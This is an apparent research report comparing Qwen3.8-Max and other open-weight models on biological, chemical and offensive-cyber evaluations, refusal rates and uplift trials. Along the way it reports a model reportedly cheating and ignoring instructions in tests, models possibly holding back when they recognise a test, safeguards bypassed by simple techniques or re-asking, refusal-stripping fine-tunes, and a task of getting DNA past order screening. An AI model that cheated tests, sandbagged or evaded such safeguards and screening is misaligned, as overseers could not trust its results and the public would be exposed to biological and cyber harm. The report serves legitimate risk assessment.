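| VCT, text questions only | 107 | Below 52 | 21.1 | About 54 on the full test (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Qwen3.8-Max must have scored below 52 per cent on VCT, because it ranked behind GLM-5.2 (56.4 per cent), Inkling 1T (55.5), and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tied for third at 52. Reflection AI left out the 172 questions that need images, which the text-only downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max could not have answered.

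Qwen3.8-Max was nearly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on routine laboratory methods. It was almost five points behind GPT-5.5 on human pathogens, but that gap is too small to mean much. With 100 questions, a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about five points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The same calculation gives a standard error of about five points for WCB, where Qwen3.8-Max was almost 25 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in grading could account for some of it, since SecureBio and Reflection AI graded the answers separately. SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.5 also vary, from 53.2 per cent for a version it tested before release to about 59 per cent in its later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the lower figure is ten points above Qwen's.

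Qwen3.8-Max therefore seems close to the best Western models in practical troubleshooting but well behind them in rare specialist knowledge. For a novice trying to follow a known method, help with troubleshooting would matter more than rare knowledge. The model would be less useful to a specialist attempting something new, who would need that knowledge.

These results are not unusual for an open model. All 13 models scored above the human reference on HPCT, with scores from 48.3 to 61 per cent, and the top five were within one point of each other. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max on MBCT and 4.5 points higher on WCB.

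Reflection AI also gave the models two tasks from SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, in which a model uses software instead of answering questions. One task was to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make. The other was to get a sequence past software that checks DNA orders for dangerous material.

Qwen3.8-Max was not among the three models that succeeded in every scored attempt at the design task. On the screening task, it scored below Kimi K3, which led with 46.2 per cent. Each task used only ten sequences and nobody made any DNA, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen with a real order. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals could reliably evade one commercial screening system, but that the method would be inconvenient in practice.

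### Refusals of dangerous biological requests

SecureBio tests safeguards separately. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models with 398 biological requests that they believe a model should refuse when a member of the public asks, along with 144 harmless ones. Biologists with doctorates wrote all the requests. Each model received every request ten times, and three other models judged whether its replies contained the requested information, but not whether that information was correct.

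| Model | High-risk requests refused (%) | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Below 30 | Marshall and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 397B | About 30 to 33 | Marshall and colleagues |
| Qwen3.7-Max | About 30 to 33 | Marshall and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-Max | At most 35.9 | Reflection AI |
| GPT-oss 120B, OpenAI's open model | 47.1 | Marshall and colleagues |
| GPT-oss 120B | 61.3 | Reflection AI |
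| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | Marshall and colleagues |

The ranges for Qwen follow from the models' positions in the two rankings. Marshall and colleagues count Qwen3.7-Max as an open-weight model, but Alibaba has not released its weights.

GPT-oss 120B's refusal rate was 14 points higher in Reflection AI's test than in SecureBio's on the same requests. The two groups used different judges and ran each request a different number of times. The small difference between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max is therefore not evidence that Alibaba strengthened its safeguards.

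All the Qwen models answered most of the dangerous requests, which made them more permissive than the leading closed models but fairly typical of open ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6 per cent and answered 379 of the 398 requests at least some of the time. Marshall and colleagues note that one model's strict refusals offer little protection when a user can turn to a permissive model of similar ability. If Alibaba made Qwen refuse everything on the list, a determined user would lose little unless the alternatives gave worse answers, and BioTIER does not measure the quality of answers.

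### Chemistry

Most of the chemical evidence comes from one test, the 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025) gives results for three small Qwen2.5 models as Alibaba released them. The table adds the expert scores used in a July 2025 study by Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, along with the best Western results from that study.

| Model or group | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP chemistry (%) |
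|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 50 |
| Human experts | 60.5 | 43.3 |
| Best Western model | 87.7 (o4-mini) | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is within four points of the Shanghai score in both subjects, so the two groups' measurements broadly agree. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored higher than the experts in biology and matched them in chemistry. It is unlikely to have a specialist's knowledge of either subject, so WMDP scores above the expert level are poor evidence of expert ability.

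In biology, testers have moved on to harder questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. A set of difficult tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated in those tasks. Chemistry has no widely used equivalent of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) that could separate new models in the same way.

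Scores on WMDP chemistry have also stopped rising in step with general progress. In November 2026, the 13 models Reflection AI compared scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent, so the best did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash had 16 months earlier. Qwen3.8-Max finished outside the top three, so it scored no higher than 77 per cent. Beam, with over 500 billion parameters, scored 62.4 per cent, less than the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored in the Shanghai study.

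This is partly because Reflection AI did not let the models reason before answering, and took whichever of the four answer letters a model gave the highest probability. When Qwen3-32B also answered without reasoning, its Shanghai score was slightly below Beam's. Much of WMDP also tests background knowledge that is probably in any large model's training data, and models that have learned it get similar scores. With 408 questions, the standard error is more than two points, so small differences in rank mean little.

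Other chemical tests mostly measure different things. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which has over 30,000 items on how responsibly a model handles hazardous chemical knowledge, and ChemEval, which covers general chemical ability. Amazon wrote its own questions for *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). They require a model to recognise a chemical from a picture of its structure, assess the hazard and decide whether to answer. Such a test combines knowledge and safeguards, so its score doesn't clearly measure either.

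Chemistry also gets less attention from the groups that build the hardest tests. SecureBio concentrates on pandemics, which chemical weapons cannot cause, and its extension of BioTIER to chemistry is only a plan, announced in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Reflection AI published results from seven biological tests and a trial with human participants, but from only one chemical benchmark. No published test seems to show how well any Qwen model can troubleshoot chemical work, or whether it helps a person do it. The lack of alarming chemical results for Qwen is therefore only weakly reassuring.

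### Human trials

No published uplift trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included a Qwen model. The closest is Reflection AI's trial of two open models, in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other source of information. A specialist then marked the plans against 14 criteria.

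The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of the group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would be 1.1.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The mostly zero scores suggest that five hours with a capable open model is not enough for a typical novice to write a credible plan. But an attacker could spend months on a plan, and the one high score is a reason not to judge by the typical participant alone.

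Two larger projects did include people without AI help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based work. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants with AI help were about four times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

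The tests in that project included VCT, MBCT, HPCT and WCB, so its results are relevant to Qwen3.8-Max. If Qwen scores well on these tests, a novice who uses it will probably score well too. However, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help, so even on written tests, some of a model's ability was lost when a person had to ask the right questions and decide which answers to trust.

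The other project was a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants carried out harmless procedures that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. The trial used leading models from mid-2025, and nothing suggests that Qwen was among them.

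AI help did not significantly increase the number of people who completed the work, and most people in both groups failed. The researchers estimated that it made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI help reduced success, to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. This is weaker evidence of a benefit than it looks because the 17 results are not independent. The same people performed many of the steps, and someone who is careful at one is likely to be careful at the next.

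### Whether knowledge or hands-on skill is the main barrier

These trials are relevant to an old dispute in biosecurity over whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of practical skill stops most would-be attackers. A model with Qwen3.8-Max's scores removes much of the barrier if the main obstacle is knowledge, but those scores matter much less if it is practical skill.

The argument that skill matters rests on the difference between the two novice trials. Novices using models scored about four times as high on written and computer-based tasks, but models had a small and uncertain effect in the laboratory. Some laboratory skill is physical, and people learn it by repeating a procedure until it works. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge and note that written tests cannot measure it. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and somewhere to work unnoticed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative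 (NTI), a security organisation, still describes the gap between what AI can compute and what people can do in a laboratory as a significant constraint in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. VCT gives this view some support. It was designed to test knowledge that scientists supposedly learn only at the bench, and models outscored the scientists. If that knowledge can be put into words, a model can pass it on to someone who has never had a mentor. Ho and Berg also observe that expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

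The laboratory trial is the best evidence so far, and it favours skill, but less strongly than its headline result suggests. Its uncertainty range includes a doubling of success, which Anterola and colleagues suggested as a possible threshold for biology. The models were also weaker than today's. On the virology test, o3 scored 43.8 per cent in 2025, while several open models now score above 50 on the text questions. Ho and Berg warn that such trials may overstate uplift by supplying a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, and may understate it because participants have less time and motivation than an attacker would.

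How much Qwen3.8-Max helps probably depends on who is using it. A novice lacks both knowledge and skill, so better advice alone may not help them much. A trained biologist who has never worked with viruses already has laboratory skills and can sense when an experiment is failing, and may lack only the specific knowledge that VCT and HPCT measure. That person could gain more from Qwen3.8-Max than any of the novices in these trials gained from the models they used. No published trial seems to have tested how AI help affects experienced biologists' laboratory work.

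## Offensive cyber tests by governments and independent researchers

Two government bodies publish the most detailed cyber tests of Chinese models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In mid-2026 they published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but neither has published a cyber score for any Qwen model. The direct evidence on Qwen comes from smaller tests by security researchers and companies.

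CAISI tests frontier models from China because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the September 2025 announcement of CAISI's first such tests. In the same announcement, the US commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates", so a sceptical reader might suspect that the tests favour American models. CAISI limits one kind of bias by choosing its benchmarks before it sees the results, and AISI later reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2.

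### How CAISI and AISI test a model

| Test | What the model has to do | Limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into attacks | 300 messages per flaw | Share of milestones reached |
| CTF-Archive | Solve 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks | 1 million weighted tokens per task | Share solved |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Solve 70 separate security tasks | 2.5 million tokens per attempt, five attempts | Average success rate |
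| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 100 million tokens per run, ten runs | Average steps completed; number of complete attacks |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash up to running any code the attacker wants. A model can therefore reach a fair share of the milestones without producing an attack that takes over the target.

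The model also doesn't have to find the flaw, which is a separate skill, so the government scores are better evidence about exploiting known weaknesses than about discovering new ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that every existing benchmark for finding flaws in source code has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

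CTF-Archive is a set of challenges that CAISI selected from a platform at Arizona State University. Its token limit counts everything the model writes at full weight but discounts most of what it reads. The limit is fairly tight, so a model gets no credit for a task it could solve only after many more attempts.

AISI has 96 tasks in total and uses 70 narrow ones to compare new models with old ones. These cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Of the 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit an expert with more than ten.

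The Last Ones is the 32-step range that Anterola and colleagues use in their proposed cyber threshold. It has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the rest of the attack on its own.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran both on its own servers. It tested the American models with their external filters switched off but their trained refusals still in place. Testing without the filters is the right way to compare capability, but it makes the closed models look more useful to an attacker than their public versions are.

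### CAISI's combined scale

CAISI combines results from different tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. With ability A and difficulty D both in points, the chance p that a model solves a task follows from

p / (1 − p) = 10^((A − D)/400)

The left-hand side is the odds of success. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, not the success rate. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task has odds of 1 to 4. With 400 more points, its odds are 10 to 4, a 71 per cent chance. If its chance is already 90 per cent, the same gain raises it only to about 99 per cent.

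CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published combined scores for five subjects rather than scores for cyber alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

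The scale lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, but it gives each model a single ability score. That works well if the same tasks are hard for all models. A model that was excellent at web attacks but very poor at cryptography would get a middling score that didn't reflect its ability in either area.

### Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Kimi K3 results come from a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI reported its results for the other two models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

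| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Western comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (%) | 32, estimated from a subset | 39.3 | No result | GPT-5.5: 70.5; Mythos Preview: 65.6; Opus 4.8: 48.4 |
| ExploitBench (%) | No result | 21.4, later 24 | 32 | Mythos Preview: 57.2; GPT-5.5: 40.7; Opus 4.8: 38.1 |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | No result | – |
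| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Below Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 for the most capable US models |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | None reported | None reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best models |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In CAISI's tests, which included private benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CTF-Archive it only matched GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The gap between the two sets of results is a reason to be careful with any developer's account of its own model, though Alibaba may not test its models the way DeepSeek does.

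CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and about level with Opus 4.6 on the combined cyber scale. Opus 4.6 scored higher on CTF-Archive, by 46 per cent to 39.3, but each score is uncertain by about three points. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4 to 24 between two CAISI publications in the same month, so a gap of two or three points on that test is weak evidence of a difference between models. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that.

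Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench without ever running its own code on the target. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The score alone does not show how many attacks a model completed, so models with similar scores, such as Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 (38.1 per cent), may differ on that measure.

Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which would meet the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. One success in ten gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.3 to 45 per cent for the true success rate, and six in ten gives 26 to 88 per cent. These intervals overlap, so the average number of steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models.

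Refusals hardly affected any of these results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in a separate test, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, and AISI got around this by asking again.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. Extra attempts help only if each has some chance of working, and DeepSeek's chance may be close to zero for the later stages of the range.

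### How far open models trail

AISI estimates the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the narrow tasks and by just under seven on the ranges. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. AISI therefore estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those it tested internally from January to September 2025.

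Other estimates are similar. The UK AI Security Institute earlier estimated the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other groups' data. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by Lyptus Research, gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.AI model. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer, but it covers mathematics, science and other subjects as well as cyber.

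All of these figures compare an open model with closed models that already existed. They can't be used to predict when open models will match the best closed ones, particularly after a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

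Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. The company reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The same article emphasizes GLM-5.3's narrow win over Mythos 5 on another benchmark, CyberGym. That win means very little, because Epoch AI thinks CyberGym can barely distinguish top models any more.

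Outside testers broadly confirmed the improvement:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Irregular, a security research company, had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.
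- Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that it can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had argued in April that such abilities would spread, so it had a stake in what its assessment found. GLM-5.3's scores are also harder to trust because the model ignored instructions and cheated to get correct answers in separate tests by Irregular (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Even so, three outside testers with different interests all found the model strong. If GLM-5.3 really is close to Mythos Preview at exploit development, the lag on that skill was about four months, even after the April jump.

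### Why there is no government result for Qwen

AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it was released, and it planned to test Kimi K3 for the same reason. CAISI also concentrates on the strongest Chinese models. Neither body set out to survey every large Chinese developer.

The only Qwen result in CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models concerns political censorship. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used Qwen3-Next-80B as a comparison when measuring how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party positions. CAISI did not include Qwen in the cyber part of that evaluation. Unpublished results may exist, because AISI has not named the open models it tested internally in 2025 and CAISI has not listed the 35 models behind its overall scale.

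The omission is weak evidence that Qwen was not in the lead. Several Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models were already available when CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open model, so CAISI presumably thought them weaker. But the omission doesn't show how far behind they may have been, because even a close second would have been left out.

The July tests also came before Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released openly in August. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Qwen3.8-Max had been out for more than a month by then, so the statement would place it below GLM-5.3 if CAISI had tested both. The ranking has no bearing on Qwen3.8-Max if CAISI had not tested it and was comparing GLM-5.3 only with models it had evaluated.

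### Direct evidence on Qwen

Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, but Epoch AI gives no Qwen score in its account of the index. Many of the index's scores come from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic and from AISI's charts. These sources contain little about Qwen.

The most informative test is by the security researcher Noah Lebovic. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, April 2026) compared models on ten penetration-testing scenarios. In each, the model had to find and exploit a real flaw by itself. Lebovic's team had discovered the flaws, one of which allowed account takeover at a major American bank. Because the flaws were not public, no model could have learned the answers in training. Each model had budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens.

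| Qwen version | Lebovic's finding |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Regularly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Regularly outperformed Opus 4.6 in some scenarios |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Did far worse than its public benchmark scores suggested |
| Small models of the previous generation | Could not complete the evaluation |

Lebovic plots the success rates but gives no percentages, so the size of Qwen's advantage is hard to judge. Opus 4.6 was two months old at the time, so on this kind of task Qwen3.6 Plus lagged by less than AISI found for GLM-5.2. But the test had only ten scenarios, all involving flaws that one team happened to find. Refusals may also have lowered Opus's success rate if Lebovic used the public version. Lebovic adds that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM-5.1, the Chinese model that is the article's main focus, and that the small Qwen model is not a general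 substitute for Opus.

The small model's result is more striking as evidence about open-weight models, because Alibaba seems to have offered Qwen3.6 Plus only as a hosted service, while a compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs on a laptop. The small model uses only 3 billion parameters per token but still beat the much larger Opus in some scenarios. A few months earlier, small Qwen models had failed to finish the test.

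Lebovic wrote the article to dispute the White House's claim that models distilled without permission match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Private, unpublished flaws are a good way to test the White House's claim. The claim that Alibaba distilled Opus 4.6 is separate, and Lebovic treats it as an allegation.

In another April test, *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) ran small models locally for the security company TrustedSec. The models included Qwen3.5-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 from the French company Mistral. According to a summary by Mark0 of the same title, the target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for training. Local models had pass rates of up to 98.5 per cent when a single step was enough, but struggled with attacks that needed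 several dependent steps. The highest figure may not be Qwen's. Many solutions to Juice Shop have also been published, so some of the easy successes may reflect memorised solutions.

*Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compares Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and four other Chinese models with Opus 4.7 at finding crackaddr, a flaw in old email software. It attributes much of the narrowing gap between the Chinese models and Opus to the software around the model and to further training. The evidence for this is limited because the test covers only one flaw, and a well-known one.

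The security company MindFort tested Qwen 3.8 on its own benchmark and rated it good "for cheap breadth" in security work. This is one of the few cyber assessments of the current Qwen generation, but "Qwen 3.8" could refer to Qwen3.8-Max or to a much smaller release. MindFort also sells a rival system and argues that a raw open model isn't enough, so it has an interest in finding Qwen useful but incomplete.

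Academic benchmarks add less than one might expect. McGrath cites a survey in which only about a quarter of the papers on AI for offensive security had tested local or small models, while most relied on GPT-4 or similar services. The clearest percentages for Qwen are still those from Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 run of Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. They can be placed beside Western scores from CAISI:

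| Model | Tester | Cybench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Shanghai AI Lab | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Shanghai AI Lab | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CAISI | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | CAISI | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | CAISI | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model | CAISI | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | CAISI | 73.5 |

Shanghai AI Lab scored DeepSeek-R1 eight points higher than CAISI scored the original model and about ten points lower than CAISI scored the May 2025 update. A ten-point difference between the two testers could therefore come from the set-up or the exact model version. The gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 is far too large to explain this way, but Qwen3-32B was a fairly small model from April 2025, and Alibaba's largest open model now has 75 times as many parameters.

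Token budgets can matter as much as the choice of model. Lyptus Research measures ability by the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex this was 3.1 hours, but it rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the model's failures with 10 million tokens, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The measure has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the gain equaled about ten months of progress, more than the lag that AISI estimates. Part of the gain may come from the second try. Even so, a Qwen result at 30 messages, as in the Shanghai test, is hardly comparable with an Opus result at 25 million tokens.

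### Why short tasks and long attacks give different gaps

Nearly all the Qwen evidence comes from short tasks or single flaws. AISI found a lag of four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks and nearly seven on ranges, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. The chances of completing each step multiply, as they do for the stages of a biological attack. For a 32-step attack with the same chance at every step:

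| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 98% | 52% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

A test of separate tasks would barely distinguish the first two models, but the first would finish the long attack almost three times as often. Real models can retry a failed step, which reduces the effect. They can also lose track of a plan or fill their working memory with irrelevant output, which increases it.

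The steps of a real attack also differ in difficulty, and one hard step can stop several models at the same place. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until about step 11 and then stalled. GPT-5.3-Codex also averaged about 11 steps in the results that Anterola and colleagues cite. That model came out in February 2026, three months after Opus 4.5, which AISI uses for its comparison. Both had results similar to GLM-5.2's, so its lag on this range could be four months or seven, depending on which one it is compared with. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

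A shorter task can be harder than a long attack. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range once but never took full control of V8 in 41 ExploitBench tasks. The range rewards linking many moderate weaknesses, while ExploitBench requires very deep work on a single piece of heavily defended software. A criminal trying to break into small, neglected company networks needs the ability to link weaknesses much more than the ability to exploit heavily defended software.

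Qwen3.6 Plus did well in Lebovic's scenarios but could still succeed or fail on a long cyber range. The closest evidence is Shanghai AI Lab's PACEbench, in which the closed Qwen3-Max tied for the best score on chained attacks but completed none of them. No open Qwen model from 2026 seems to have a published result on The Last Ones or a similar range.

### What changes when someone is defending the network

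The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also deliberately included an attack route. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The tests therefore leave out stealth almost entirely. With 100 million tokens, a model can try a very large number of commands, and a noisy failure on the range only uses up tokens. On a monitored network, the same failure might lead someone to disconnect the machine, change the passwords and close the route the model was using. The model would then have to detect that it had been discovered, work out which of its information was still valid and perhaps wait days before trying again. The range also does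 not test whether a model can get into the network or recognise that a target has no usable weakness and move on.

Defenders would presumably lower every model's score, though perhaps not equally. The score of a model that succeeds by trying everything would fall more than that of one that picks the right action early. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so open models are not necessarily less efficient attackers.

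A person can also supply some of what the model lacks. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of their operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The attackers broke the work into smaller pieces for the model. For a group working this way, a model's success on short tasks may matter more than whether it can finish a 32-step attack alone. The published evidence of Qwen's cyber capabilities is strongest for short tasks.

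## What a downloaded model can do beyond its published score

Someone who downloads a model's weights can write better prompts, add tools, spend more on computing and change the model itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that tests of open weights should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. Most published tests of Qwen cover only the model as Alibaba released it, so their scores may be too low. Other errors push scores up. The table gives the likely direction of each error and the main assessors who checked for it.

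| Source of error | Likely effect on Qwen's capability score | Who checked, and on which models |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses questions | Too low | OpenAI, on Qwen3 Thinking and others; AISI and Concordia AI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Weak prompts, few tools or a small budget | Too low | OpenAI, on gpt-oss; CAISI, on GLM-5.2 (prompts only) |
| No further training | Too low | OpenAI, on gpt-oss |
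| Test questions in the training data | Too high | OpenAI, on Qwen3 Thinking and others; CAISI, on GLM-5.2; Concordia AI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Answers looked up during the test | Too high | OpenAI, on models with a browser (not Qwen); Concordia AI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Answer options to choose from | Too high | OpenAI, on Qwen3 Thinking and others |
| The model recognises the test | Too low, if it holds back | Concordia AI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro |

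### OpenAI's worst-case study of August 2025

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI first trained a near-final version of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. It then trained two versions further, neither of which it released. One was trained on biology, with access to a web browser, and the other on capture-the-flag tasks.

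For comparison, OpenAI tested open models from other developers, including Qwen3 Thinking (probably Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507). It tested Qwen without further training or a browser, and acknowledges that the results therefore underestimate Qwen's worst case.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows its biology results as charts, so the percentages below come from a web summary of the paper. The expert scores come from OpenAI. Except on the long-form questions, the expert score is the one that the top fifth of experts reached.

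| Test | Qwen3 Thinking | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Browser added | Biology training added | OpenAI o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 67.8 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 63 |
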